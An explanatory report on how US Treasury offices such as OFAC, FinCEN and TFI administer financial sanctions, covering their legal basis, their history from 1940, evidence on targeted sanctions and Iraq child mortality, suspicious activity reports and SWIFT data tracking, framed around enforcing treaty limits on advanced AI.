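# The US Treasury's sanctions bureaucracy and the capacity to enforce agreements through finance

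## How US financial sanctions work and which offices run them

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, payments or property for reasons of foreign policy or national security. Governments impose financial sanctions by forbidding banks and others who hold money to serve a particular person, company or country. The main administrator of US sanctions is the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It publishes the Specially Designated Nationals list (SDN list), which includes thousands of people and organisations, as well as ships and aircraft. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person or organisation.

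Since 2004, OFAC has been part of the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI). A treaty body would need some equivalent of these offices, or access to them, to enforce limits on advanced AI by cutting violators off from finance.

### One blocked payment

Suppose a trading company in Turkey buys machine parts from a manufacturer in Malaysia, and the contract sets the price in dollars. Neither the companies nor their banks are American. But the buyer's bank keeps its dollars at a US bank in New York, in a correspondent account (an account that one bank holds at another). To pay the seller, it instructs the New York bank to send the money on. The New York bank briefly controls the funds, which is enough for US law to apply. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the sanctions chapter of the US bank examiners' manual, uses the same case (the FFIEC is the council through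 which federal regulators agree on examination standards). It says that a US bank handling a transfer between two offshore banks must block it if one of the parties is on OFAC's list.

Software at the New York bank compares the names in the payment instruction with the list. The law does not require banks to use software for this. According to OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a bank must not deal with a target and must block the target's property, however small the payment. An alert may be false because different people can share a name, so staff hold the payment while they check the other details.

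Suppose the match is real and the Malaysian manufacturer is on the list. The bank must carry out the payment order but put the money in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, and may not send it back to Turkey. Nobody can cancel or amend the order without OFAC's permission. The bank reports the blocking to OFAC within 10 business days, and then every year for as long as it holds the money. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that title to blocked property stays with the blocked person, who cannot withdraw, transfer or use it. The Turkish buyer, who may never have heard of the list, also loses the use of the money and can only apply to OFAC for its release.

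If no listed person has an interest in the payment but the trade itself is forbidden, for example because the goods are going to North Korea, the bank rejects the payment instead of freezing it. If the manufacturer is not listed but a listed person owns half of it, OFAC's "50 percent rule" still makes it a blocked company. A New York bank passing money between two foreigners can hardly be expected to know this. OFAC says that the funds are still legally blocked, but that it would not pursue a bank that was only an intermediary, had no direct relationship with the company and had no reason to know who owned it.

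That concession matters because liability is otherwise strict, so OFAC can fine a US person who did not know the transaction was illegal. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or, according to the examiners' manual, twice the value of the transaction if that is larger. A bank that reports its own mistake may have the base penalty halved, and OFAC also gives credit for a good compliance programme. Banks therefore have strong reasons to pay for the screening themselves, and they check far more payments than OFAC, a fairly small office, ever could with its own staff.

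Foreign banks care about US sanctions because they risk losing their dollar accounts as well as individual payments. OFAC can penalize a foreign bank by cutting off its correspondent accounts in the United States. The bank could then no longer route dollars through New York for any of its customers, including the great majority with no connection to a sanctioned party.

### From a national emergency to a name on a list

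The authority to stop the Turkish payment comes from Congress, which passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies and extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. According to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), committees discovered in the 1970s that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, both meant to restrain Presidents. Most sanctions programmes now rest on these two statutes.

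The President must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. Section 203 of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, then allows the President to prohibit payments "between, by, through, or to any banking institution" where a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Because the clause includes "through", it covers payments that only pass through a bank in New York. A separate clause allows the President to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The President can confiscate property, with the government taking title to it, only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

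The President then issues an executive order setting out whom the sanctions may target and which officials decide. Executive Order 13818, for example, blocks the US assets of people whom the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, finds responsible for serious human rights abuse. OFAC then writes detailed regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) counts 45 sets of them. In the last step, designation, officials determine that a person meets the criteria in the order, and OFAC publishes the name. Some criteria concern a person's conduct, while others concern their status, such as being an official of a certain government. Most programmes also cover anyone who acts for a blocked person or gives them material support.

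Congress kept a weak check on the first step. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President tells Congress that it will continue. Some of the experts whom Casey and colleagues cite consider these renewals a formality, and the record supports that view. By September 2025, in Casey and colleagues' updated count, Presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA and 46 were still in effect, including the first, declared over Iran's seizure of US embassy staff in 1979. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the President's signature. The Supreme Court found that kind of provision unconstitutional, and Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency.

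In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Most of the national emergencies in force still serve as the basis for sanctions.

A President can start or end a sanctions programme without a vote in Congress. The second Trump administration ended the emergencies over Ethiopia, Hong Kong and the West Bank. This discretion lets a President punish violations quickly, but makes it hard to promise punishment years ahead.

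Some programmes have a different legal basis. The Cuba sanctions still rest on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 authorises the US to carry out sanctions that the Security Council orders. Congress can also legislate sanctions directly, as it did in 1999 against foreign drug traffickers and in 2026 with an act on Russia and Iran.

### Kinds of sanctions, and licences

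Comprehensive sanctions forbid most trade and finance with a whole country. OFAC currently gives Cuba and North Korea as examples. Targeted sanctions apply to particular people and organisations. *Economic Sanctions* (2020), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites the Somalia programme, which covers people who threaten that country's peace and stability but does not restrict ordinary trade with Somalia. Many programmes are named after a country but apply only to listed persons, so the name is a poor guide to the type of sanctions.

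Sectoral sanctions apply to firms in a chosen part of an economy, or to certain activities related to it. Executive Order 13662 allowed the Treasury Secretary to choose sectors of the Russian economy to target, such as energy, mining and financial services. These sanctions often do not block property. OFAC keeps separate lists for milder restrictions, such as a ban on trading a company's shares, and people on those lists may still own and use property in the United States.

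All these rules bind "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone inside the country, and US companies with their foreign branches. Some also apply to foreigners, who may not cause a US person to break the rules, as a foreign bank does if it hides a listed customer's name from its correspondent bank in New York. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when no American or dollar account is involved. The penalty may be being added to the SDN list or losing US correspondent accounts.

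OFAC writes that explicit secondary sanctions used to be confined to a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, but have become more common, and that most programmes have always let it sanction foreigners for "material support" to a listed person. Secondary sanctions are hard to distinguish from ordinary designations, and a lawyer could use either term for the example GAO gives. In February 2017 the Treasury listed 13 people and 12 entities, some for supporting Iran's missile programme and some for acting on behalf of a branch of its Revolutionary Guard.

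OFAC can also issue licences for transactions that its rules would otherwise prohibit. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. One, for example, lets banks deduct reasonable service charges from blocked accounts. A specific licence permits one applicant to carry out a particular transaction, and OFAC issues it after reviewing the case, often in consultation with the State Department. Foreigners also benefit from general licences, because they do not generally risk sanctions for a transaction that an American could carry out without a specific licence. Licences let the government ease pressure without taking anyone off the sanctions list. The Congressional Research Service mentions energy licensing for Venezuela, Russia and Iran among the recent decisions that have drawn a reaction in Congress.

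### Who does what

TFI has "over 1,000" employees, according to the Treasury Department's *Terrorism and Financial Intelligence* page. The page lists five components, four of which matter for sanctions. The fifth is a small asset forfeiture office that the U.S. Code also places under TFI.

OFAC is the office that works on sanctions full time. When GAO studied it in 2020, it was divided into four offices: one for policy, regulations and licences, one for investigating targets, one for compliance and enforcement, and one for support.

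In its budget request for 2027, the Treasury Department describes the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) as the main regulator under the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law against money laundering, and as the national financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses reports from banks. FinCEN's analysts pass on leads about possible sanctions targets and violators, but sanctions are a small part of its work. In fiscal year 2019, 26 FinCEN staff had some sanctions duties, which together amounted to two full-time posts, compared with 217 at OFAC.

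The Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) belongs to the US intelligence community. It researches targets, estimates what sanctions on them might do, and clears secret reporting for use in public documents. Without that clearance, OFAC could not explain many of its decisions. The Office of Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes (TFFC) handles policy and diplomacy. It represents the United States at the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and presses foreign governments to act as well after a designation.

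GAO asked each agency which of five jobs it performs. For the offices that matter most here, the answers were as follows.

| Office | Developing policy | Choosing targets | Guidance and compliance | Licensing | Investigation and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FinCEN | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| OIA | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| TFFC | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
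| State Department, sanctions office | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Justice Department, National Security Division | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Federal bank regulators | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A "yes" in GAO's answers can mean very different amounts of work. OFAC issues the Treasury's licences, for example, while TFFC advises on whether they fit wider policy. The offices' work does still overlap. *Rethinking Treasury's Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Office* (Zerden and Lyngaas, 2026) counts three policy offices and two intelligence units inside TFI and argues that they duplicate one another's work. Zerden and Lyngaas are former Treasury officials proposing a merger, so they have a reason to emphasise duplication, but GAO's answers also suggest overlap.

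The State Department supplies foreign policy guidance. In 2019 its sanctions office coordinated the department's part in 25 of the 30 active programmes. The office also prepares its own designations under powers the President has delegated to the Secretary of State. The Commerce Department controls exports and keeps a separate export blacklist, the Entity List.

The Treasury's sanctions offices cannot prosecute. OFAC can fine a company, but if someone has broken sanctions wilfully and the government wants a prison sentence, the case goes to federal prosecutors at the Justice Department. The department's National Security Division also reviews some proposed designations for legal soundness, and OFAC asks the department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to agree before listing a trafficker whom DEA agents are already investigating.

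Bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, routinely inspect banks. Their examiners review a bank's sanctions controls during regular anti-money-laundering examinations. Several regulators have agreed to tell OFAC about serious weaknesses and about apparent violations that the bank has not reported. The regulators can also order a bank to fix its controls or impose their own penalties. OFAC therefore benefits from an inspection system that was set up for other purposes and whose staff it does not employ or pay. A new enforcement body would have to arrange to use existing inspectors or hire its own.

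### OFAC before 1990

The Treasury administered sanctions against Britain before the War of 1812 and trade restrictions against the Confederacy during the Civil War. OFAC's direct ancestor is the Office of Foreign Funds Control, which President Roosevelt set up by executive order on 10 April 1940, just after Germany invaded Norway. The office first froze assets that people in occupied countries held in the United States, so that Germany could not get them by coercing their owners. Once the United States had joined the war, the office turned to blocking enemy property and forbidding trade with the Axis. It also helped to run the Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals, a public blacklist similar to the SDN list.

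The Treasury abolished the wartime office in 1947, and within a year the remaining work on frozen funds had moved to the Justice Department. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, President Truman declared a national emergency and blocked Chinese and North Korean assets. In December the Treasury created a Division of Foreign Assets Control to administer the freeze, and OFAC dates its founding from that month. The division opened on 17 December 1950 and became the Office of Foreign Assets Control on 15 October 1962, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

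During the Cold War, the Trading with the Enemy Act was the main legal basis for US financial sanctions until the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) replaced it for new emergencies, starting with Iran in 1979. Sanctions under both laws in this period usually targeted a foreign state or its government.

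## From trade embargoes to targeted financial sanctions, 1990 to 2001

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions much more often after the Cold War, with twelve cases in the 1990s compared with only two between 1945 and 1990, according to *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner 2011), a review of research on targeted sanctions. The best-known cases were the comprehensive sanctions on Iraq, Haiti and the former Yugoslavia. The Iraq embargo was by far the most severe, and its unpopularity was a major reason governments turned to freezing the money of particular people and companies.

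### The embargo on Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. A US-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army early in 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and made lifting it depend on Iraq destroying its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and it could no longer freely sell the oil that paid for imports. Bombing had also damaged its water, electricity and sewage systems. Drezner cites estimates that Iraq's GDP fell by roughly half and that the price of a family's monthly food rose 250-fold in the first five years.

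Most policymakers expected a quick coup, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion of 2003. Several lines of research that Drezner reviews suggest that embargoes often fail to unseat such rulers because a government that controls the few goods still coming in can reserve them for its supporters and leave everyone else to bear the shortage.

In April 1995 the Council offered partial relief through the oil-for-food programme. Iraq could export oil again if buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the money could be spent on food and medicine. Slow negotiations with Saddam Hussein's government delayed the start until 1996, and according to one close observer, supplies did not improve greatly until March 1998. The programme replaced a near-total trade ban with supervision of the money. But Iraq could still choose its customers and suppliers, and Iraqi officials used this to collect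 secret surcharges and kickbacks.

Drezner gives three reasons why the embargo on Iraq lost support. It did not seem to work, although he credits it with denying Iraq the ability to develop weapons of mass destruction. It encouraged smuggling and corruption. And much of the world blamed the United States and the UN for the suffering of ordinary Iraqis. When a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, in May 1996 about reports that half a million Iraqi children had died, she replied that "the price is worth it".

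### The dispute over child deaths

The half-million figure came from household surveys in which interviewers asked women when each of their children was born and whether and when any had died. Researchers then calculated how many children per 1,000 live births died before the age of five in each period. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces the three surveys that shaped opinion in the 1990s.

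| Survey | Area | Earlier death rate per 1,000 | Later death rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | whole country | 43 (1986–90) | 128 (January–August 1991) |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), 1995 | Baghdad | 33 (before sanctions) | 245 (after sanctions) |
| UNICEF, 1999 | centre and south | 59 (1990) | 116 (1991), 142 (1998) |

The 1991 survey covered months of war, bombing and rebellion, so it could not isolate the effect of the embargo. The FAO survey was small and relied on field staff from the Iraqi government, but researchers used it to estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers returned to the same women in 1996 and 1997, this time with international supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths and found that some recorded as child deaths had been miscarriages or stillbirths. One of the researchers published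 these corrections in 1997, but they received little attention.

UNICEF's survey was far larger, with about 24,000 households in the centre and south, and an independent panel found no problems with it. UNICEF's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Opponents of the 2003 invasion cited the survey as a warning, and Tony Blair later cited its death rate to defend the invasion. In the centre and south, however, the Iraqi government had again supplied the interviewers.

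Researchers carried out three more national surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, and none shows a huge rise in child deaths after 1990. All three put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of UNICEF's figure. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that women were leaving out deaths and interviewed every household again, but the rate was still low. *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq*, written when only two of these surveys were available, called deliberate manipulation by the Iraqi government "probable". Dyson and Cetorelli, drawing on all three surveys, consider the manipulation clear.

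The evidence is indirect and does not show whether officials falsified the answers in the field or during data entry. But three surveys are unlikely to have all missed the same enormous rise, and Saddam Hussein's government had an obvious motive to invent one.

Even without the half-million figure, there is a humanitarian case against the embargo, though it concerns hardship more than mass death. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and the later surveys show a slight rise in child mortality between 1990 and 1991. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry estimate that health funding fell by 90 percent during the 1990s. The same paper reports that income per person had already fallen by 57 percent during the war with Iran in the 1980s, so it is hard to say how much of the later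 hardship sanctions caused.

Rationing and growing skill at evading the embargo probably kept some children alive. They also made Iraqis more dependent on the government that the Council was trying to weaken.

The wider argument that sanctions damage health does not depend on Iraq. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a study of many countries, finds that sanctions do about as much damage as armed conflict. Such comparisons are difficult because they have to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that provoked them.

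### Interlaken, Bonn–Berlin and Stockholm

The search for an alternative began before UNICEF published its figure in August 1999. Switzerland had held two seminars in Interlaken, on 17–19 March 1998 and 29–31 March 1999, according to the document list of its economics ministry, SECO (2016). Government officials, central bankers, private bankers, UN staff and academics discussed whether many countries could freeze the assets of the same named people. A UN report of the time, reposted by the Global Policy Forum, judged such sanctions technically feasible but said nobody had yet tested whether they worked. The process produced a manual with a model Security Council resolution in 2001.

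Identifying the targets was a large part of the problem. The sanctions scholar Sue Eckert recalled in Canadian parliamentary testimony, published by openparliament.ca, that the UN once listed a man as "Big Freddy" and gave no other detail except his country. No bank could match that entry with a customer. Fitzgerald complained more generally in *Smarter "Smart" Sanctions* that governments designed targeted sanctions without enough thought for the businesses that had to apply them.

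Germany organised a similar process for arms embargoes, travel bans and aviation bans, starting in Bonn in November 1999 and ending in Berlin in December 2000. Specialists from 28 countries, including every Council member, attended the Berlin meeting. They reviewed model resolutions that settled details such as whether a travel ban should cover a leader's family and whether an arms embargo should cover brokers. Brzoska (2001), who edited the results, wrote in *Design and Implementation of Arms Embargoes and Travel and Aviation Related Sanctions* that the work was necessary because such measures had often had little or no discernible effect. Many neighbouring states could not control their borders, and some arms exporters could not control their own dealers.

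Sweden announced a third process in October 2001, when the Council received the Swiss and German results. The Stockholm meetings dealt with implementation. Their final report, *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2003), includes a model law for states that had no legal means of enforcing UN sanctions, with separate versions for common law and civil law countries. It also recommends training for police and customs officers and proper procedures for adding and removing names on sanctions lists.

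These reforms gave the UN better texts, but it still depended on national governments to locate the money to be frozen. *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber, 2001) praised the reforms but criticised member states' poor compliance and the UN's lack of permanent capacity to monitor sanctions. The Council ordered a freeze on Taliban funds in 1999, before the meetings had ended. *UN Targeted Sanctions* (United Nations University, 2017) records that the Council has imposed no new comprehensive sanctions since 1994.

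### Colombian traffickers and front companies

The United States was developing its own method of targeted sanctions at the same time and already had an agency in the Treasury to carry it out. In October 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12978, which declared a national emergency over drug traffickers based in Colombia. The order named four leaders of the Cali cartel and blocked their property. It also let the Treasury add any person or company that gave them material support, acted for them, or belonged to their business network.

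That second power changed OFAC's work. Under an embargo on a country, a bank mainly needs to know where a customer or payment comes from. To block a cartel's wealth, officials must find out which businesses its leaders control, often through relatives and nominees. The early targets included a large Colombian drugstore chain that sold ordinary medicines. Traffickers could transfer a company to a new owner or open another under a different name, so OFAC had to keep investigating after it published the first list.

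A January 1995 order had already applied a similar approach to groups that used violence to disrupt the Middle East peace process. The Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act of December 1999 extended the drug programme to traffickers anywhere in the world. Under the act, the President names the main traffickers in a yearly report to Congress, and the Treasury can then add the people and companies that help them. The President does not have to declare a national emergency first.

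The programme against the Cali cartel could succeed just by making drug profits harder to bank and invest, because the United States was not trying to negotiate with the cartel. This is a more modest aim than forcing a government to change its policy, and the difference matters when judging whether targeted sanctions work.

### Do targeted sanctions work better?

The most systematic evidence on UN measures comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. Its database covers all UN targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014. According to the Graduate Institute's *Targeted Sanctions* page, the database divides 23 country programmes into 63 episodes, with a new episode usually beginning when the Security Council significantly changed the measures or their targets.

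The researchers distinguished three purposes of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by making forbidden activities harder, and to signal that it has broken an international norm. For each purpose, they scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the contribution of UN sanctions from 0 to 5. They counted sanctions as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, the score for sanctions that reinforced other measures.

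*How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker, who led the consortium, and van Bergeijk, reports that by this standard sanctions succeeded in coercing 10 percent of the time and in constraining or signalling 27 percent of the time. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Sanctions score 4 for coercion only if the target meets most of the Council's objectives, but they score 4 for constraint if the target faces higher costs and makes minor changes of strategy. The researchers also had to judge how much sanctions contributed when other measures were in use. Diplomacy or mediation accompanied 97 percent of the episodes, and force or the threat of it accompanied 62 percent.

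These figures cannot show that targeted sanctions work better than embargoes, because the consortium left comprehensive sanctions out of its database. In an older collection of nearly 200 cases, covering many kinds of sanctions, about one in three was judged a success. But when the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of that collection in 1997, he put the rate at about 5 percent. Differences in success rates between databases therefore mostly reflect how researchers define success.

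Drezner argues that targeted sanctions spread because they suited governments and humanitarian groups with different aims. The United States and Britain wanted to keep sanctions available, Russia, China and France resented an Iraq embargo that they could not alter once they had approved it, and humanitarian groups wanted to spare civilians. Targeted sanctions also disrupt so little trade that governments can leave them in place indefinitely, whether or not the target concedes. Drezner cites later work by Brzoska, who found that arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time, while the governments imposing them became more satisfied with them.

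Drezner goes further and concludes that targeted sanctions are often worse than broad ones at extracting concessions. Targeted sanctions depend on unhappy elites to pressure the ruler, while broad sanctions may also work by causing mass unrest or bringing down the government. Some of the reformers agreed that the early UN embargoes had achieved more. This evidence is weaker than the argument about politics, because Iraq, Haiti and the former Yugoslavia all faced military force as well as sanctions. Drezner accepts that targeted sanctions are generally more humane, but the United Nations University warns that they can affect a whole population when banks refuse all business with a country.

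Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands, such as handing over suspects, than with vague ones, and that about 40 percent of successes come in the first year. They also consider threats more effective than sanctions already in force. A treaty could state its demands precisely and threaten penalties in advance. This may deter some violators, but it could also give others time to stockpile goods and find other suppliers and lenders.

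## The founding of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence and the data it draws on

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States applied the method it had developed against Colombian drug traffickers to terrorist groups. On 23 September, President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13224, which blocked the property of named terrorists and let the Treasury add to the list anyone who gave them money, goods or services, or was "otherwise associated" with them. The 1995 terrorism order had covered only groups that threatened the Middle East peace process, while the new one applied worldwide.

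By May 2004 the government had listed 368 people and organisations under the order, including well over 25 charities, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Nominations of John O. Colvin, Stuart Levey, and Juan C. Zarate* (2005). Finding more was getting harder. A drug cartel has large sums to hide, but a terrorist cell may live on small transfers of honestly earned money. Stuart Levey, the first head of TFI, told the House later in 2004 that investigators of money laundering use a telescope to look for large movements of cash, while investigators of terrorist financing need a microscope (*Testimony of Stuart A. Levey*). A donation that ends up with a terrorist group can look like any other, so a bank often cannot recognise it without outside information.

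### More power and fewer investigators

The Treasury lost most of its investigators soon after it gained this power. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security took over the Customs Service and the Secret Service, and most of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms moved to the Justice Department. The Treasury kept the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency.

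Officials disagreed about how much damage this did. Myers (2004), who had worked on terrorist financing at the Treasury and the White House, told the Senate in *Statement of Joseph M. Myers* that the reorganisation had "decimated" Treasury enforcement. He recalled that Customs had used its financial investigators against sanctions violators and illegal money remitters after the attacks. Levey, then a Justice Department official, testified at the same hearing that the change had done no permanent harm to the Treasury's work on terrorist financing. But he was the administration's nominee and could hardly have said that it had crippled the department. He also acknowledged that the loss of the agencies called for some reorganisation, which he said the new office was partly meant to provide.

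Myers did not want the Treasury to rebuild what it had lost. He thought its headquarters had wasted effort competing with the Justice Department for cases, believing the "fantasy" that it supervised the agencies' operations. He wanted the Treasury to concentrate on intelligence analysis, financial regulation, support for other agencies' investigations, and sanctions.

The new structure took about seven months to put in place. In late 2003 Congress created the post of assistant secretary for intelligence at the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary John Snow and leaders of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on the outline of a larger office. The Treasury announced TFI on 8 March 2004, and two days later the President said he would nominate Levey to lead it as under secretary and Juan Zarate, a Treasury official, as one of two assistant secretaries. Snow signed the founding document, Treasury Order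 105-17, on 28 April. The Senate confirmed Levey on 21 July.

Under the Treasury Department's *Establishment of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence* (2004), OFAC and FinCEN both report to the under secretary. They and much of the policy staff had already existed for years. The main addition was the intelligence office, OIA, which the order made responsible for coordinating intelligence work across the department and meeting the needs of OFAC and FinCEN.

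The office had little money at first. Deputy Secretary Samuel Bodman expected to spend up to $2 million and hire up to 15 people in the rest of that fiscal year, according to testimony reprinted in *Treasury Unit to Consolidate Anti-Terrorist Financing Functions* (2004). Myers complained that nobody had budgeted for analysts to work under the new intelligence chief, so the chief would have to take them from OFAC and FinCEN, weakening both. Zarate told the Senate that OFAC spent 40 percent of its resources on terrorism and 35 percent on country programmes, much of the latter on Cuba.

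### Data in separate channels

The Treasury received three streams of information: FinCEN's reports from banks, OFAC's research on targets and violations, and secret reporting from the intelligence agencies. According to Route Fifty's *Treasury moving to disrupt terrorist financing*, Levey told a House committee in August 2004 that the department had generally kept them in separate channels, a problem the reorganisation was supposed to fix. A FinCEN analyst could therefore see a strange transfer without knowing that the CIA was interested in the recipient, and an OFAC investigator who knew about the recipient might not see the transfer.

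Myers also disliked how each office used its own information. He said OFAC's analysts wrote formulaic papers arguing for blocking someone's property, when officials needed neutral accounts that could equally support prosecution, diplomacy or continued surveillance. FinCEN's analysts answered police requests on something like an assembly line, and they needed training, better equipment and higher security clearances.

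The choice between these uses matters because publishing a name warns the target. Levey testified that following money was sometimes more valuable than stopping it. Lee Hamilton, vice chair of the commission that investigated the attacks, said at the August hearing that cutting off al-Qaeda's funds had proved essentially impossible, but that tracking them was an effective way to find its members. On this view, listing people was one purpose of the new office but perhaps not the main one.

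### Suspicious activity reports

The largest of the three streams comes from private firms. A bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, usually within 30 days, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. Casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers and insurers have similar duties. In the report, the firm identifies the people and accounts involved and describes what seemed wrong.

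Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must file even when nothing looks wrong. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower count of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year, slightly more than half of them from banks and credit unions. The different twelve-month periods are unlikely to explain a gap this large, but both counts show filings rising.

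FinCEN keeps the reports in a database. An analyst can enter a name or account number in a search tool called BSA Search, after the Bank Secrecy Act, and read any report that mentions it. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to the tool, and ran 2.5 million searches in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems and ran another 61 million searches that way. Many of those are probably automated checks, so the total is a poor measure of how often a person reads a report.

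The table gives FinCEN's figures for how many people under FBI investigation appeared in suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, and for the share of active investigations linked to those reports or to cash reports.

| FBI programme | People named in suspicious activity reports | Suspicious activity reports | Active investigations with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
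| Organised drug crime | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Transnational organised crime (foreign terrorist organisations) | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

These programmes together account for about 20,000 reports, or less than half a percent of the year's filings. Other agencies use the database too, so the share that helps someone is certainly higher. IRS investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their criminal cases, but only about one investigation in ten began with a suspicious activity report. The reports seem much more useful for filling in existing cases than for starting new ones. They also seem least useful against terrorism, which TFI was founded to fight, and this is consistent with Levey's microscope comparison.

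FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users, and 90 percent of respondents said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's value.

Zarate called the reports "mere leads" that did not prove a crime. They also depend on banks that have their own reasons not to report. The week before the Senate hearing, regulators had fined Riggs Bank in Washington $25 million for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act by failing to monitor embassy accounts properly and to report suspicious activity in them.

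The government can also ask banks for information. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a law enforcement agency can have FinCEN send the names of suspects to thousands of financial institutions, which search their records and reply only if they find a match. The agency then needs a subpoena or other legal order to get the account records. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive replies, about nine for every name. Only 58 of the requests concerned terrorism. Section 314(b) lets banks that register with FinCEN share suspicions with each other, so a bank that sees part of a scheme can ask another bank about the rest.

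### Payment messages from SWIFT

Suspicious activity reports cover only transactions that a firm with US reporting duties found suspicious. The Treasury gets a wider view from SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks worldwide. A SWIFT message normally gives the names and account numbers of the payer and the recipient, and identifies the banks involved.

Shortly after the 2001 attacks, the Treasury began subpoenaing SWIFT for messages stored at its US data centre. This became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which stayed secret until the *New York Times* and other newspapers exposed it in June 2006. That November a committee of European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken EU privacy law by handing over the data.

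The subpoenas worked because SWIFT kept a copy of every message in both Europe and the United States. At the start of 2010 it switched to separate European and American zones, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to continue as before. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement. Critics objected that SWIFT would hand over messages in bulk, most of them about people not suspected of anything. The Parliament accepted a revised text in July 2010 on condition that Europol, the EU's police agency, could block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*.

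The revised agreement still allows bulk transfers. Each month the Treasury requests four weeks of certain types of messages from certain regions, and OFAC's director gives the final approval. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and SWIFT then has to supply the data. The Treasury stores the messages for up to five years in a database unconnected to any other. Its analysts must enter their reason for suspecting a link to terrorism before each search. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission can watch searches as they happen and block them.

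The latest published review, the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), covers the three years to November 2021. It reports that Europol received 33 requests and took about two days to check each one. Europol never had to ask for more information, because the Treasury had improved its supporting documents over the years. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches that analysts ran, questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad.

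EU reviewers examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. This is weak evidence, because finding none in 20 would not be surprising even if one search in ten broke the rules. The overseers' work is more reassuring, since they examine every search and the Treasury shares no results until they have finished.

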